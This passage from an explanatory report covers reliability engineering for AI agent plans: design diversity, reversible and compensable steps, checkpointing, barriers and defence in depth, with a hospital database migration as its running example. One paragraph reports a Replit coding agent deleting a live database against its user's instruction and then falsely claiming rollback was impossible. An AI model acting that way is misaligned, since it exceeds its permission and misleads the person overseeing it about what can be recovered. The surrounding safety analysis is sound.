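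Two good plans for the same mission can look completely different, so the rover did not use voting to choose between plans. The same problem arises when several AI systems vote on a whole plan, since their plans can differ without any of them being wrong. The rover instead switched models when planning took too long or a plan failed during execution. Waiting for a faulty plan to fail made recovery less effective, because by then the rover could sometimes no longer reach a goal.

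The experiment shows that a second method can rescue a plan, but it doesn't measure how often two methods share a flaw. The researchers planted faults only in the first model, which excluded shared faults by design.

An easier option is to run the same program on slightly altered data. Powell and colleagues call this data diversity and say that it can help when a fault appears only for rare input values. The hospital could export its records once by table and once by patient, or in batches of different sizes. A crash caused by a particular batch would then probably not recur, but a table missing from the first export would still be missing from the second.

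Diversity also has drawbacks in operation. Hauge and colleagues warn that technicians who look after many kinds of equipment get less practice with each and can make more errors as a result. The hospital's staff would have to understand two export methods and know which differences between their results are harmless.

### A clearer specification

If every version starts from the same unclear instruction, even very different models may misread it in the same way. In the interceptor specification, two conditions left unclear how to measure an angle. The two readings are mathematically equivalent, but some programs failed because comparing numbers with a small tolerance can make the readings give different answers in borderline cases.

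Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis doesn't quite support this. The circle mistake was much more common, and there the programs used the wrong geometry even though the specification was clear enough. A worked example with three points almost in a line might have prevented it, but they did not test a revised specification.

A clear specification can also be wrong. The hospital's instruction to export the listed tables missed the allergies, which "Export every table in the database's catalogue" would have included. Ghanem argues that people have to keep authority over the specification, because checks against a wrong one will all pass. A reviewer with limited time may therefore do more good by reading the shared instructions carefully than by examining a third version of the export.

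### A second channel that may be perfect

None of these remedies justifies multiplying two failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which a different kind of multiplication is valid. Their system has two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and presumably contains faults. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may plausibly contain none.

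Let a be the probability that A fails when needed, and b the probability that B is not perfect. If B is perfect, the system can't fail, because B always works. If B is imperfect, we can assume the worst and suppose that it fails every time A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ a · b

The bound holds even if A and B fail on the same inputs. Whether B is perfect doesn't change from one input to the next, so hard inputs can't create a link between B's imperfection and A's failures. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, describe this as a way around the problem that the failure probabilities of two channels known to be fallible can't be multiplied.

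In the hospital, channel A could be the AI agent that judges whether the new database is complete. Channel B could be a short program that compares every record in the two databases and blocks the deletion if any is missing or different. The deletion goes ahead only if both approve. If the agent approves 0.5% of incomplete databases, and there is a 10% chance that the program has any fault, the old database is wrongly deleted in at most 0.05% of cases where the new one is incomplete. If the chance of a fault is 1%, the limit is 0.005%.

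The first figure equals the βq term for β = 10%, but it rests on different evidence. The hospital would need a record of many failures to estimate β, whereas to argue that b is small it needs a program short enough to examine completely, and perhaps a mathematical proof that the program never allows a deletion while a record is missing. Another language model could hardly serve as channel B, because nobody can plausibly claim that it never makes a mistake.

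Another difficulty is that an assessor's beliefs about a and b are not independent, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Suppose the hospital's engineers think it equally likely that they understand the databases well, with a = 0.001 and b = 0.01, or badly, with a = 0.009 and b = 0.19. The averages are 0.005 and 0.10, and their product is 0.0005. But averaging the product over the two possibilities gives 0.00086, because both channels are less trustworthy if the engineers have misunderstood the databases.

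The method also depends on having a property that is simple to check, such as whether every record in the old database is also in the new one, as long as nobody is still adding records. Many steps in a long plan have no such test. For example, a short program can't establish whether a proposed treatment is the best one for a patient, or whether a research plan addresses the right question. Using different models and methods can still reduce shared mistakes in those steps, but it doesn't give the hospital a comparable guarantee.

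## Keeping steps reversible until their results are checked

People who can't tell from a plan whether a step is right may still be able to tell from its result. Keeping the step reversible until they have checked the result lets them correct a flaw they missed in the plan. The hospital's reviewer approved the incomplete table list because it looked plausible. Once the wards are using the new database, a doctor who opens the file of a patient with a known penicillin allergy can see that the allergy entry is missing. If the old database still exists, staff can copy the entry across.

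Let r be the share of missed flaws that someone notices and undoes in time. The probability that a step does lasting damage then falls from q to

q(1 − r)

At q = 0.005 and r = 90%, the probability of failure per step is 0.0005. This raises the success rate of a 100-step plan from 61% to 95%, and that of a 1,000-step plan from 0.7% to 61%. A reviewer who missed only a tenth as many flaws would achieve the same, but checking results may be easier because they provide evidence not available in the plan.

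A flaw counts towards r only if staff notice it while they can still undo it, and the undo works. If staff notice 90% of initially missed flaws in time but can fully undo only 80% of those, r is 72%, and the 100-step plan succeeds 87% of the time.

r also differs between steps, and it is zero for a step that nobody can undo. Suppose five of the 100 steps are irreversible and r is 90% for the rest. The plan succeeds 93% of the time, and those five steps account for about a third of the remaining risk.

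### Reversible, compensable and irreversible steps

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents by what it takes to undo them. Actions that only read information need no undoing. A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, an agent that creates a file can delete it. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can make the outcome acceptable. A traveller can cancel a booking and pay a fee, for example, and a company can send a correction after a mistaken email. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of some data, has no acceptable remedy at reasonable effort or expense.

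How reversible a step is depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Deleting the old database is irreversible if no backup exists, but reversible if the hospital has a complete one and can restore it. Staff can rewrite a discharge letter until they send it, but once the patient's doctor has acted on it, they can only send a correction.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, whoever undoes the change must have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A log of everything an agent did might meet only the first condition.

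Compensating actions come from database research. A database usually protects a group of related changes by treating them as a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. Other users may have to wait for the data until the transaction finishes, which is impractical if it lasts for hours. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into a saga, a series of short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each with its own compensating action C. If the saga fails after the j-th transaction, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

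T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Compensating actions may not restore the original state, because other users may have acted on the intermediate results. If a saga books the last seat on a flight and cancels it an hour later, the seat is free again, but a customer who found the flight full in the meantime may have booked a different flight.

Researchers have adapted sagas to AI agents. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one system, SagaLLM, that generates compensating actions when it constructs a workflow and runs them in reverse if the workflow fails. Another, STRATUS, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken so that a separate agent can undo them. These systems let an agent reverse its steps, but a planner's misunderstanding can spoil both a step and the compensating action meant to offset it, as the wrong table list did with the hospital's backup. A saga also needs a signal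 that something has gone wrong, as do the fallbacks in a fault-tolerant plan.

Once someone has found a flaw, the agent has to decide how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues studied this decision for users who change their instructions while an agent is working. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the most efficient choice is to return to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. In tests with simulated tools, returning to that point gave results about as good as starting again, while discarding about one-fifteenth as many completed steps. A missed flaw differs from a change of mind, but the choice of how much work to keep is similar.

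Zhai and colleagues also point out that a better planner can't make it easier to undo what an agent has already done. Undoing gets easier only if the agent has better tools for it or delays the irreversible steps.

### Putting irreversible steps last

The hospital's original plan deletes the old database as soon as the wards have moved. A safer version adds checks and delays the deletion.

| Step | How staff can undo it | What they check first |
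|---|---|---|
| Export and load the records | Empty the new database | The plan has passed review |
| Switch the wards over | Switch back and copy new entries across | Every record in the old database is in the new one |
| Lock the old database | Unlock it | The wards have worked normally for a week |
| Delete the old database | Restore a backup | A trial restore has worked, and nobody has needed the old database for a month |

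For the trial restore, staff load the backup onto a spare machine and compare it with the old database. Until they do this, they are only assuming that the backup works. The trial would reveal that the allergy table is missing from the backup, provided staff check against the old database's own catalogue instead of the faulty list.

Locking a database before deleting it can reveal whether any program still depends on it. If a forgotten program, perhaps in the billing office, still reads from the database, the lock stops it from working and someone complains, which is why system administrators call this a scream test. The lock affects users almost as a deletion would, but staff can reverse it in a minute.

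In the fault tree for the first plan, the hospital permanently lost a record in about one migration in 95. If staff find and repair 90% of those problems before the deletion, the rate falls to about one in 950, even without a backup. But waiting for faults to show up in daily use is less reliable than comparing the databases. Faults that affect many patients show up quickly, while staff might not open the file of a patient who comes once a year until long after the month is over.

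Designers of sagas use a similar order. They put the steps they can compensate for first, so the system can go back if something goes wrong. A single step then commits the system to going ahead, and the system can safely repeat each later step until it succeeds.

Some plans can't leave their irreversible steps until the end, because later steps depend on them. For example, a laboratory may have to use up a tissue sample to learn which test to run next. The planner can sometimes limit the possible loss by using only part of the sample first, or by rehearsing the step on something expendable. The hospital could first run its whole migration on a copy of the database, where the deletion would do no harm.

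### When undo stops working

A step that is reversible today may not be next week. After the switch to a new database, doctors enter new records only there. If staff go back to the old database a week later, they lose a week of entries unless they have been copying them across.

Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file after a colleague had changed another paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the saved, edited and current texts removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, this method left the decision to a person.

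In a similar database test, the undo deleted a table that the agent had created, along with a row that someone had since added to it. This returned the database to its state before the agent acted, so a check against that state alone would have counted the undo as a success.

A mistake can also disable the means of correcting it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its software. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already received it crashed whenever they started, so they couldn't stay online long enough to get the correction. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines. Technicians had to start many of them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines first and waited for the results, about 85,000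 would have crashed. The company has since introduced staged releases for such files.

An agent's account of what it can undo may also be wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the agent and had told it not to change anything without permission. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Had he believed the agent, he might have treated a recoverable loss as permanent. Wrongly believing that a backup works would be worse. A trial restore before the deletion guards against both mistakes.

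### Acting on assumptions where mistakes are cheap

Verifying everything before each step is slow, but acting on assumptions risks permanent damage. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, propose asymmetric knowledge-level replanning, which lets an agent take reversible steps on assumptions but requires proof before irreversible ones. They tested it in simulations of an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole, where a language model plans a rover's work and a separate control program decides which of the planned actions the rover may take.

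In one mission, a power unit has shut down because a module inside it failed. The inventory lists a spare, but it doesn't work. The only good modules are in units that are still running. Removing one damages its connector permanently, so the rover has to ask Earth for permission. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon sink below the horizon, cutting off contact.

The control program keeps a list of facts about the base and marks each one true, false or undecided. Apart from a few facts trusted at the start, such as the units' positions, only measurements can settle whether a fact is true or false. The planner may base guesses on the inventory, but neither the inventory nor the planner's claims can change the list.

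Each action has preconditions, which must hold for it to work as intended. The control program applies one of two rules:

- It allows a reversible action unless it knows that a precondition is false.
- It allows an irreversible action only if it knows that every precondition is true.

The rules differ only when a precondition is undecided. The rover may try to pick up a part where the inventory lists it, because a wrong guess only wastes time, but it must not remove a module from a running unit until it receives permission.

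If the planner proposes an irreversible action with undecided preconditions, the program finds the least demanding set of measurements that would settle them all before any deadline, and the rover takes those measurements first. If no such set exists, the rover stops and reports which action it could not safely take. The program lets the rover guess before a reversible action, but if an attempt based on a guess fails, the rover must measure before relying on the same guess again.

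After each action, sensors check its effects. If the readings don't show whether an effect occurred, the program marks that fact as undecided, even if it was previously recorded as true or false. For example, if a camera image doesn't show whether the cargo landed on its stand, the program replaces any earlier "true" on its list with "undecided", since the old value may be outdated.

If the initial facts and every conclusive measurement are right, then everything marked true is true. An irreversible action runs only when all its preconditions are marked true, so it never runs when one is false. This safety proof holds even if the planner is incompetent or dishonest.

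Huang and colleagues compared their method with two rules, one that always acts on assumptions and one that verifies the preconditions of every action. They counted an action as hazardous if it was irreversible and one of its preconditions was false. The run times in the table are relative to the fastest successful run of the same mission.

| Rule | Trials with a hazardous action | Median relative run time |
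|---|---|---|
| Act on assumptions | 7% | 1.13 |
| Verify everything | 0 | 1.50 |
| Verify only before irreversible actions | 0 | 1.10 |

The hazard figures come from 21,000 simplified trials per rule in which every observation was correct. Some trials used an inventory whose entries were all false, and others used a planner that always misplaced irreversible actions or left out the measurements before them. The run times come from only 27 detailed simulations per rule. They also make the asymmetric rule look slightly better than it should, since its median run took 991 seconds, compared with 801 for acting on assumptions and 1,098 for verifying everything.

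Huang and colleagues replayed 2,033 trials that included a hazardous action. In 1,405 of them, nobody had measured the precondition that turned out to be false. In another 616, a measurement had been inconclusive. The remaining 12 resulted from a wrong inventory entry, and none resulted from the faults the researchers had planted in the planner.

The language model made the same kind of mistake in the detailed simulations. In 58 runs under the asymmetric rule, it proposed 19 irreversible actions with an undecided precondition, and the researchers inserted four more. The control program held back all 23. Under the rule that acts on assumptions, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. In six of these, the rover delivered cargo to an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't retrieve it. The asymmetric rule usually prevented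 this with a single label reading of about six seconds.

Verifying everything can also make a task impossible. The rover needs empty jaws to read the label on a stand. If it is already holding something, it has to put that down first, but the strict rule requires it to confirm that the spot is free. In some trials, it could not confirm this without taking a reading, which it could not do with its jaws full. The asymmetric rule lets the rover try to put the item down without that confirmation.

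Under the same approach, the hospital would export and load the records on the assumption that the table list is complete. If it wasn't, the hospital would lose a few hours. Only the deletion would have to wait until staff had verified all its preconditions.

### When the observations are wrong

The guarantee depends on correct observations. Huang and colleagues also ran trials with random measurement errors. The asymmetric rule still led to no hazardous actions when up to 2% of observations were wrong. When 5% were wrong, two trials in 1,000 had a hazardous action, and when 10% were wrong, four in 1,000 did. In the detailed simulations, 0.7% of sensor readings were wrong.

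These figures are reassuring only about random errors, because the trials drew each error independently. If a check shares the planner's mistake, such as a comparison that uses the same incomplete table list, repeating it won't reveal the mistake, and the rule would permit the deletion.

The rule also checks only the preconditions that someone has written down, so the hospital could still lose the night's entries even if every observation were correct.

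Someone also has to classify each action correctly, and an action that is reversible when it succeeds may not be reversible when it fails. Huang and colleagues treated picking up and putting down most items as reversible, but the rover dropped something in 10 of 196 attempts. In five runs under the asymmetric rule, an item came to rest where the rover couldn't pick it up, and the planner gave up. None of these counted as hazardous actions, because the rover had done nothing the researchers classified as irreversible.

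### How often to check

A checkpoint is a saved state that a plan can return to. If an error is detected immediately, the latest checkpoint predates the error and is safe to use. But if an error goes unnoticed until someone checks, any checkpoint saved in the meantime contains the error, and returning to that checkpoint brings it back.

Keeping several checkpoints helps only if at least one predates the error. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) calculates the risk for a ten-day job on a supercomputer that keeps its last three checkpoints. An error occurs about every nine hours and stays hidden for 17 minutes on average. If saving takes ten minutes, the most efficient interval between checkpoints is about 100 minutes. At that interval, the risk that all three checkpoints contain the same error at some point during the job is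 about one in 2,600.

If each save takes only one minute, the most efficient interval between saves falls to less than 35 minutes, but the risk rises to one in two because the computer overwrites its old checkpoints sooner. The three checkpoints then reach back less than two hours instead of about five. A hospital that keeps three nightly backups has the same problem if staff take a week to notice that the allergies are missing.

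Aupy and colleagues solve this by checking the state immediately before saving it. If the check finds every error, the latest checkpoint is always good, so only one needs to be kept. The planner then has to decide how many steps to leave between checks.

Let λ be the probability that a step introduces a silent error, C the cost of a check and a save, measured in steps, and T the number of steps between checks. Spread over the interval, checking and saving cost C/T per step. An interval contains an error with a probability of about λT, and the agent then has to repeat all T steps, because it notices the error only at the end. This costs λT per step on average. The total overhead is therefore about

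C/T + λT

More frequent checks raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(C/λ), with an overhead of 2√(Cλ)

For λ = 0.005 and C = 2 steps, the best interval is √400 = 20 steps, and the overhead is about 20%. Allowing for errors in the repeated steps raises the overhead to about 22%.

| Steps between checks | Checking and saving | Repeated work | Total overhead |
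|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 40 | 5% | 20% | 25% |

The interval doesn't have to be exact. Someone who overestimates the error rate by a factor of four will check every 10 steps instead of every 20, which raises the overhead only from 20% to 25%.

For errors that are detected immediately, J. W. Young derived an interval of √(2C/λ) between saves in 1974. Such an error stops the work halfway through an interval on average, so the agent repeats only half as much work as it would after a silent error. In this example, it would save every 28 steps, with an overhead of 14%. The overhead is higher for silent errors because they are discovered late.

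Checking and saving can happen at different intervals. If a check takes as long as 0.2 steps and a save as long as 1.8, the pattern with the least overhead is to check about every nine steps and save at every third check. Errors are found sooner, and the overhead falls to about 18%. Aupy and colleagues found that saving more often than checking makes sense only when a save takes much less time than a check.

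Both figures are far below the overhead of running every step three times and voting, which is at least 200%. But voting needs no separate check of whether a result is right, while the 20% figure assumes a check that adds little work and catches every error. If the check misses a tenth of the errors and nothing reveals them later, a 100-step plan still fails about 5% of the time. Some errors also show up only after a delay. Benoit, Herault and colleagues therefore suggest keeping an older checkpoint until a later check has confirmed the newer one. If that check fails, the program returns to the older checkpoint, because the newer one may already contain the error.

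The formula comes from computers whose errors are random, so repeating the work usually gives the right result. But a flaw in a plan usually recurs when the agent repeats the step, so someone first has to find the flaw and rewrite the step. If this takes as much work as ten steps each time, it adds 5 percentage points to the overhead however often the hospital checks, so the best interval between checks stays the same.

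### Undo in the tools that agents use

Whether an agent can undo a step depends largely on its tools. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software. Of these, 333 only read information. They labelled the other 203 as follows.

| Class | Tools |
|---|---|
| Restorable | 31 |
| Compensable | 18 |
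| Hard to recover | 39 |
| Irreversible | 115 |

By this count, more than half of the tools that change something do so irreversibly. But the study is a preprint by two people, who drafted the labels with AI help. One of them then reviewed 150 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of the 148 he rated, he agreed with 75, put 67 in a less reversible class and put six in a more reversible one. The study's definition also counts any message to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it. The count is therefore better evidence that irreversible tools are common than of their exact share.

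The protocol lets a tool carry hints that it only reads data, that it may destroy data or that it affects the outside world, but it has no hint for how to undo an action or how long that will be possible. A tool's name is also an unreliable guide to whether its action can be undone. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and reopened it, a plain text field came back intact in Chromium and Firefox but empty in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

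One approach is to stop agents from doing anything they can't easily undo. Kang and colleagues tested this with a program that looks for a way to reverse each proposed action and blocks the action if it finds none that is good enough. They ran six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, and the strongest model's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the blocking may still have been worthwhile in some cases. But many useful tasks end in an action that is hard to undo, which is a reason to check such actions instead of forbidding them.

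*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate ordinary applications. The user specifies what should change and what must stay the same, such as postponing a meeting without altering a flight booking. A separate program checks fresh images of the screen before the system counts the task as complete. The interface also marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. In a study, 37 people felt more able to recover from mistakes and trusted the agent more than with a chat interface. Tasks in both conditions used replayed runs with the same outcomes, so the study measured how people felt about recovery, not whether they recovered more often.

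Few studies of agents that keep information between tasks address recovery. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 435 works on these agents and found a way to roll back decisions in only 27. Their collection is incomplete, but they searched for work on rollback and related topics, so they probably didn't understate its share by much. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become corrupt, or what resources it took, so there is still no good basis for estimating r for these agents.

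## Defence in depth: barriers that contain a wrong step

Voting and undo will miss some flaws, so a plan also needs barriers, which are safeguards that stop or limit harm after a step has gone wrong. Unlike a repeated step, a barrier doesn't produce the right result. One such barrier is the pharmacy's own allergy list, which can block a dangerous prescription.

A barrier can be much simpler than the steps whose flaws it contains, and one barrier can cover many steps. Suppose each of 100 steps carries a missed flaw with probability 0.005, and any missed flaw would lead to a dangerous prescription. Without a barrier, 39% of migrations lead to a dangerous prescription. If the pharmacy's check fails one time in ten, about 4% do. Voting on every step would do better, but the hospital would have to repeat all 100 steps. But the pharmacy's check doesn't make the plan succeed more often, and the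 hospital still has a faulty database to repair in 39% of migrations.

### Five levels of defence

Defence in depth means placing several barriers in succession, each meant to work if the earlier ones fail. Nuclear engineers have developed the idea furthest. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), a report by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels. The last column of the table adds a rough counterpart for the hospital.

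| Level | Aim | Means in a nuclear plant | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures and abnormal operation | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation | Careful planning and review |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Control, limiting and protection systems | Comparing the two databases after the load |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | Switching the wards back to the old database |
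| 4 | Keep a severe accident from getting worse | Additional measures, accident management | Blocking prescriptions that conflict with the pharmacy's list |
| 5 | Limit the consequences of a release | Emergency response outside the plant | Treating a patient who has had an allergic reaction |

At first, engineers put several physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. Nothing protected the barriers themselves, so engineers added levels of equipment and procedures, originally three, to keep them intact. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 then drew attention to severe accidents and to emergency response outside the plant. The number of levels later grew to five, and the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses those five.

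INSAG-10 gives priority to prevention. Measures that keep a plant in its normal state are generally more effective and predictable than measures that limit damage afterwards, because equipment tends to perform worse in abnormal conditions. The same is probably true of the hospital, where checking a table list in advance is easier than tracing missing allergies on a busy ward.

The report also has a rule that if one element of the defence is missing, the presence of the others doesn't justify continuing to operate. If the hospital's backup fails its trial restore, for example, the migration should stop, even if the other safeguards work. People are often tempted to break this rule, and a planner who tolerates each broken barrier because others remain will gradually end up with only one.

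INSAG-10 calls the independence of the levels a key element. A fire, flood or earthquake can cause an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it, so designers divide the plant into fire zones and keep duplicate safety systems physically apart. Ransomware is a similar hazard for a hospital database, since it can encrypt the backups along with the records. Sometimes independent levels aren't feasible. Designers rely instead on the choice of materials, regular inspections and extra safety margins to guard against a sudden failure of the reactor's pressure vessel. A step in a plan needs the same extra care before it runs if nobody could contain the effects of an error in it.

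### When a barrier counts

The IAEA's levels don't tell a planner how much protection a particular barrier gives. The chemical industry estimates this with layer-of-protection analysis, which became popular after a 2001 book from a safety centre of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, or AIChE. The analyst takes one cause and one harmful consequence at a time, and multiplies the frequency of the cause by the probability that each barrier fails when needed. For a single run of a plan, this gives

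P(harm) = P(cause) × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

where each b is one barrier's probability of failure. The analyst compares the result with the risk that the company is prepared to tolerate for that consequence. If the risk is too high, the process needs another barrier or a better one.

A safeguard counts in this calculation only if it meets certain conditions. Instrumentation Tools' *Protection Layers*, a short guide for engineers, lists four, which for a plan amount to the following:

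- The barrier is specific, which means that it addresses the harm in question.
- It is independent of whatever caused the wrong step and of the other barriers.
- It is dependable enough to justify the failure probability that the analyst assigns to it.
- It is auditable, so someone can test it and check the records.

Suppose there is a 0.005 probability that the hospital's migration agent orders the deletion of the wrong database, the one the wards are using. Two barriers stand in the way. The agent's account has permission to delete only databases that staff have marked as retired. This limit fails one time in ten, perhaps because someone gave the account wider rights for an earlier job. The storage system also keeps every deleted database for 30 days, which makes the deletion reversible for a while. This delay also fails one time in ten, perhaps because someone switched it off to save space.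 The hospital then loses the database with a probability of

0.005 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00005

or one migration in 20,000. If the hospital tolerates one such loss in 10,000 migrations, the plan is acceptable.

But suppose that one administrator account can delete any database immediately and permanently. If the agent is using that account when it gives the wrong order, neither barrier helps. Say the agent is using it for 5% of wrong orders, which accounts for half of each barrier's failures. Each barrier still fails one time in ten, but they now fail together in 5.3% of cases instead of 1%. The probability of losing the database is 0.00026, or one migration in 3,800, and the plan is no longer acceptable. If the agent always uses the administrator account, the probability is 0.005, the same as if the hospital had no barriers.

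The multiplication was invalid because it used 0.1 for the second barrier instead of the probability that the delay fails when the permission limit has already failed, which is about 0.53 in this example. The shared account has the same effect as the beta factor for duplicated components.

In layer-of-protection analysis, a barrier that isn't independent normally gets no credit. Counting only one of the hospital's two barriers gives 0.0005, or one loss in 2,000 migrations. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* points out that this is too pessimistic if the barriers are only partly dependent, while assuming independence may be too optimistic. The hospital's true figure lies between 0.0005 and the figure for fully independent barriers. The hospital would do better to remove the dependence than to calculate it more precisely, for instance by giving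 control of the 30-day store to an account that can't delete databases and that the agent can't use.

Barriers also have to be independent of the original mistake, as AIChE's *Spotlight on Safety* states. An agent that wrongly believes a deletion is part of its task might request wider permissions to carry it out, and a busy administrator might grant them. The mistake that led the agent to attempt the deletion would then also have removed a barrier against it.

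Barriers that look separate may need the same person or system to work. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* makes this objection to counting the successive physical barriers around a nuclear site as independent layers, since detecting or delaying an intruder helps only if someone responds. In the hospital, the 30-day delay helps only if someone notices the loss within a month and knows how to restore the database. If the same technician also has to respond to alarms from the other barriers, that technician's absence can weaken all of them.

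Primatech, a safety consultancy, says that people often make mistakes in deciding which safeguards count, and that the same safeguard may count in one scenario but not another. For instance, the permission limit can stop the agent from deleting the live database, but not from deleting the old database, as planned, while the new one is still missing the allergies. The delay helps in both cases, but less in the second, because staff may take more than a month to discover the gap.

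### Barriers that have already failed

A barrier can break without anyone noticing, because daily work doesn't depend on it. If someone switches off the 30-day delay, ordinary deletions still look the same. Engineers call this a hidden failure, and it stays hidden until someone tests the barrier or needs it.

Suppose a barrier breaks at a constant rate λ, and staff test it at intervals of T and repair it immediately if it is broken. At time t after a test, the probability that it has broken is about λt. This rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so the average is

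average unavailability ≈ λT/2

This is the probability that the barrier is broken at a random moment when the hospital needs it. The approximation holds when λT is well below 1. The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT).

The table assumes a 30-day delay that breaks once every five years on average, so λ is 0.2 per year. The last column also assumes that the permission limit fails independently one time in ten.

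| Time between tests | λT/2 | Exact average | Database lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1 migration in 240,000 |
| 3 months | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1 in 81,000 |
| 1 year | 10% | 9.4% | 1 in 21,000 |
| 5 years | 50% | 37% | 1 in 5,400 |

The earlier figure of one failure in ten therefore fits a barrier that staff test once a year. Testing it monthly would make it about eleven times less likely to fail, without any change to the barrier.

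The timing of tests also matters when there are two barriers. If both have λT = 0.2 and staff test them on the same day, both are most likely to be broken at the same time, just before the next test. The average probability that both are broken is then λ²T²/3, or 1.3%, which is higher than the 1% obtained by multiplying the two separate averages. If staff still test each barrier once a year but space the two tests six months apart, the probability falls by more than a third, to 5λ²T²/24, or 0.8%.

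The formula fits valves better than software. A valve may corrode at a fairly steady rate, whereas a backup script usually stops working because something it depends on has changed, such as the database version. Staff therefore need to test software barriers after every relevant change as well as on a schedule, which for a backup means another trial restore.

### GitLab's backups

On 31 January 2017, GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, discovered several hidden failures at once. According to its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), heavy load had stopped the copying of data from its main database server to a second one. To restart the copying, engineers had to empty the second server's data directory and transfer everything again. When the transfer program hung without a useful message, one engineer suspected leftover files and tried to empty the directory again,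 but ran the command on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped it a second or two later, but about 300 GB of data had already been deleted.

GitLab had several ways to recover from such a mistake, at least on paper.

| Safeguard | Condition when GitLab needed it |
|---|---|
| Copy on the second server | Engineers had already wiped it during the repair |
| Daily backup file | None existed, because the backup program was the wrong version for the database |
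| Error messages from the backup job | The receiving mail server had rejected the emails |
| Daily disk snapshots | Nobody had switched them on for the database servers |
| Copies for the test environment | One was almost 24 hours old and another about six hours old |

GitLab restored the site from the newer test copy, which an engineer had happened to make that afternoon for an unrelated experiment. Transferring it took about 18 hours because the disks were slow. The company lost roughly six hours of database changes, affecting an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Without the engineer's copy, it would have lost almost a day of changes.

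Most of these safeguards would not have met the conditions for counting as a barrier. The second server wasn't independent of the cause, because the repair that led to the mistake also required wiping that server. The daily backups weren't dependable, and nobody had audited them. GitLab said the backups went untested because no one was responsible for the procedure. It had left the disk snapshots off partly because it assumed the other backups were sufficient. The copy that saved the data was never intended for disaster recovery.

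If each of the five rows is given a 10% probability of failure, multiplying them gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five fail in the same incident. In this incident, four failed and the fifth helped only partly. One incident can't show the true probability, but the causes of the failures existed before anyone typed the wrong command.

GitLab's planned improvements included hourly snapshots, backup monitoring, automatic restore tests, and a named owner. It chose to focus on recovery rather than on stopping engineers from running dangerous commands, because a safer delete command wouldn't protect against a failed disk. This reverses the IAEA's order of priority, which is reasonable because a company can restore yesterday's database but nobody can recall radioactive material after a release. Containing the harm also works against causes that nobody listed, which helps when the planner understands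 the work better than its reviewers.

### Holes that line up

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, created the best-known illustration of defence in depth, the Swiss-cheese model. As Dung and Mai (2025) summarise it in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, each safeguard is a slice of cheese whose holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

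Reason distinguished active failures, such as typing a command on the wrong server, from latent conditions, such as an error email that never arrives. Latent conditions may exist for years before an active failure reveals them. Having several barriers can keep them hidden for longer, because when one barrier fails and another compensates, nothing bad happens and staff may not learn of the failure. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen called this the fallacy of defence in depth.

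Critics object that the picture explains little. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, complained that it leaves out what the holes consist of, why they are there and how they line up. He also pointed out that layers aren't independent and can weaken one another, as when GitLab left its snapshots off because it trusted its other backups. Nancy Leveson's objection to fault trees applies here too, because the model shows no obvious hole when every safeguard on the hospital's deletion works but staff are still adding records to the old database.

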